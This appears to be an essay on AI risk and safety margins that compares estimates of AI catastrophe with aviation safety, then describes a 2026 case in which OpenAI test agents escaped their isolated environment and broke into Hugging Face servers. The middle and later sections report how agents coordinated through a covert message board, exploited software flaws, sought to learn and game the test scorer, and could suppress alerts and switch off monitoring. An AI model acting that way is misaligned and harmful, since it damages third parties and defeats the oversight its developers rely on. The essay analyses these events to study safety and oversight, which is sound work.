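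Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, likewise expects safety to come from many layers rather than one brilliant idea. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that detecting misuse matters more than refusing to help, because someone who wants a weapon has to get past a refusal only once but escape detection every time. If each request has a 2 percent chance of alerting an investigator, a person who needs 100 answers has an 87 percent chance of getting caught.

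Barak is less confident that there is enough time. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the industry took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre roughly a hundredfold, and he does not think AI developers have 50 years. He also does not expect a "buffer" between the arrival of AI that can do expert safety research and the widespread use of powerful AI. He thinks people can build a safety margin, but only if they start before they need it.

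Barak also thinks humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence, because the damage it could do depends on how much power others have. With its current weapons, North Korea might have conquered the world two centuries ago, but today it is poor and isolated. This argument holds only if most other AIs are trustworthy and defence is not much harder than attack. In a 2026 essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he judges that AI will probably help defenders in cybersecurity but is less sure about biological weapons.

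Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the whole discussion understates the danger. On a companion page to the book, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they say that they are not asking for proof of safety and do not object to justified risks. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, rather than one with faulty seat belts. They believe that superhuman AI would exceed anyone's capacity to control it, so a somewhat larger margin would not help. Their conclusion depends on their theory of how such an AI would behave, which critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

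### Boarding the airplane

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers of the *New York Times* to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10 percent chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board. They based the comparison on a 2022 survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

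The comparison is apt in that passengers cannot inspect the aircraft, the people who understand it best disagree, and nobody aboard survives to learn from the crash. An aviation regulator would not certify an aircraft while its engineers disagreed, because the disagreement alone would show that the theory behind the aircraft was not good enough.

But the numbers come from very different kinds of evidence.

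| | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Airline flight | 1 fatal accident in 16 million flights | A count of past flights |
| NASA mission | 1 in 270 | A limit the agency sets |
| Refinery hazard | about 1 in 10,000 a year for one death | An engineer's estimate of what companies accept |
| AI catastrophe | 5 to 10 percent | Opinions about systems that do not exist yet |

The survey answers cannot be failure rates, because a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, and no AI has caused an extinction. The researchers were giving one number for the whole future, whereas an airplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing on each trip would have a 65 percent chance of crashing within ten trips. Most of the researchers had not built the leading models, so they were more like other aircraft engineers than the ones who built the airplane. The outcome they judged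 also included a permanent loss of human power as well as death.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that such numbers should not guide policy at all. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the danger to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and better measurements settled the question.

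The asteroid is a useful example, but AI differs from it because developers learn about more powerful systems largely by building them, while astronomers can track an asteroid without bringing it closer.

Weak evidence that a risk is high is also not evidence that it is low. Suppose a passenger thinks there is only 1 chance in 1,000 that the worried engineers are right about a 10 percent chance of a crash, and that otherwise the airplane is perfectly safe. The chance of a crash is still 1 in 10,000, or 1,600 times the airline average. To lower the estimate to that average, the passenger would need a positive reason to think the engineers are almost certainly wrong, such as a tested theory or a long record of flights. This arithmetic, like the formula of Ord and his co-authors, is a better reason to demand evidence than to adopt any particular estimate.

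A society that refuses advanced AI also gives up whatever only advanced AI could provide, whereas a traveller who refuses to board a plane can usually take another flight.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where people share AI models and data, although no human had told them to. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task with software tools and little supervision. The intrusion actually happened, but it was also a near miss in the sense that it warned of larger disasters.

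OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what went wrong when the company tested how well several models could attack software. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but agents found they could leave notes for one another in an internal service for installing software. They also used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Some then searched other companies' systems for help with the test. Using exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws, they took control of several Hugging Face servers and copied a limited amount of private data.

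METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, agents had worked out how to obtain the answer to any task. They believed the automatic scorer would disqualify them for cheating, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

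The test encouraged agents to persist. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then went ahead as if someone with authority had approved.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out the service, and security staff rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the agents' message board. The leaders in charge did not know what the board was, and testing resumed. The agents had a new board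 by 8 July. OpenAI discovered the intrusion after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

The company had designed safeguards for its public products and monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it ran the tests without either. That left the isolated test environment as the main barrier, and it had flaws that nobody knew about. The company later found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test, and calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

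OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused one stage of training for its latest models, locked away the research model, and began requiring monitoring when its stronger models use tools in training or tests. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible.

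California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. It also alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). Bonta wants a court to order changes and take any profits from the alleged violations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

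If the allegation about undisclosed incidents is true, outsiders were judging OpenAI's safety from about a third of its near misses. METR wants companies to log every such incident and investigate the causes of the worst, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). In its investigation, METR could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report asked for the kind of access that American accident investigators get after a plane crash.

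### Reassurance or alarm

Some security specialists found the incident fairly ordinary. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) draws the usual lessons, such as isolating untrusted code and protecting passwords, and says the attacker's speed and independence were what was new. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, meaning that the setup was more to blame than the models' goals. Achiam, quoted in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, makes a similar point about AI cyberweapons in general, saying that the world runs on badly written software full of undiscovered flaws.

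Others dismissed the story. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) collects claims that the attack was a marketing stunt, or that it was harmless because AI has no real intentions. The column replies that a company gains little by showing it cannot control its product, and that a hacking victim has no reason to care whether the hacker is conscious. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

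The calmer specialists are right that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal. If a standard setup makes break-ins 100 times rarer, OpenAI can easily restore much of its margin. But a near miss should reassure people only if a barrier worked as designed, and here the agents got through the barrier. The harm stayed small mostly because they were trying to get the answers to a test, so the margin was thin. If they had tried to destroy data instead, OpenAI's account suggests that little would have stopped them for days.

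The incident also tests an idea from Barak's 2026 essay, which he published before the break-in became public. He argued that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or pursue it too eagerly but don't secretly work towards unrelated goals. An AI monitor with a different task would therefore have no reason to collude with the model it watches. The agents were mainly trying to pass a test, which fits his description. But agents with different tasks also pooled their work, and some drifted from their own assignments to serve what they called the "collective", which fits it less well. Monitors that read the agents' messages might be influenced in the same way.

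Monitoring has other weaknesses. Greenblatt found that AI analysis in the investigation was often wrong or left out key details, and Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan to have AI watch AI. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Boone reports that the complaint also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

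Like OpenAI, Anthropic had an incident during a hacking exercise. Claude attacked real systems after its instructions had wrongly told it that it had no internet access (Institute for Security and Technology, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026). METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These reports show that such failures are common enough to study, but their rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how many tests ended without one.

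### Recovery and scale

People have recovered from every AI incident so far. Hugging Face closed the holes in its systems, and OpenAI rebuilt its own. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep recovering, because many separate institutions would have to fail before an AI could do irreversible harm. Byrnes expects this to end once AIs can operate around the world faster than people can check them. More recoverable failures will not show who is right, since both predictions allow for them. Better evidence would be how far each failure spreads before someone stops it, and whether they stop it through a planned safeguard or by luck.

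The two sides also disagree about what people can learn from small tests. Narayanan and Kapoor trust a process of gradually giving AI more responsibility as it succeeds at what it has already been given. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a bomb will ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one a tenth as powerful. The small explosion would be harmless whether or not the large one was safe. In 1942 physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but no comparable theory predicts what an AI will do with powers it has never had.

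The July break-in offers some support to each side. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that attempts to probe the system and pass messages had been increasing for some time. These were small signs of the kind of failure that followed, as Barak would expect. But a test of one isolated agent could not have shown that hundreds would join an attack once they could read one another's messages. Before each larger run, developers could publish what the smaller tests lead them to expect, then compare it with what happens to learn how far small tests can be trusted.
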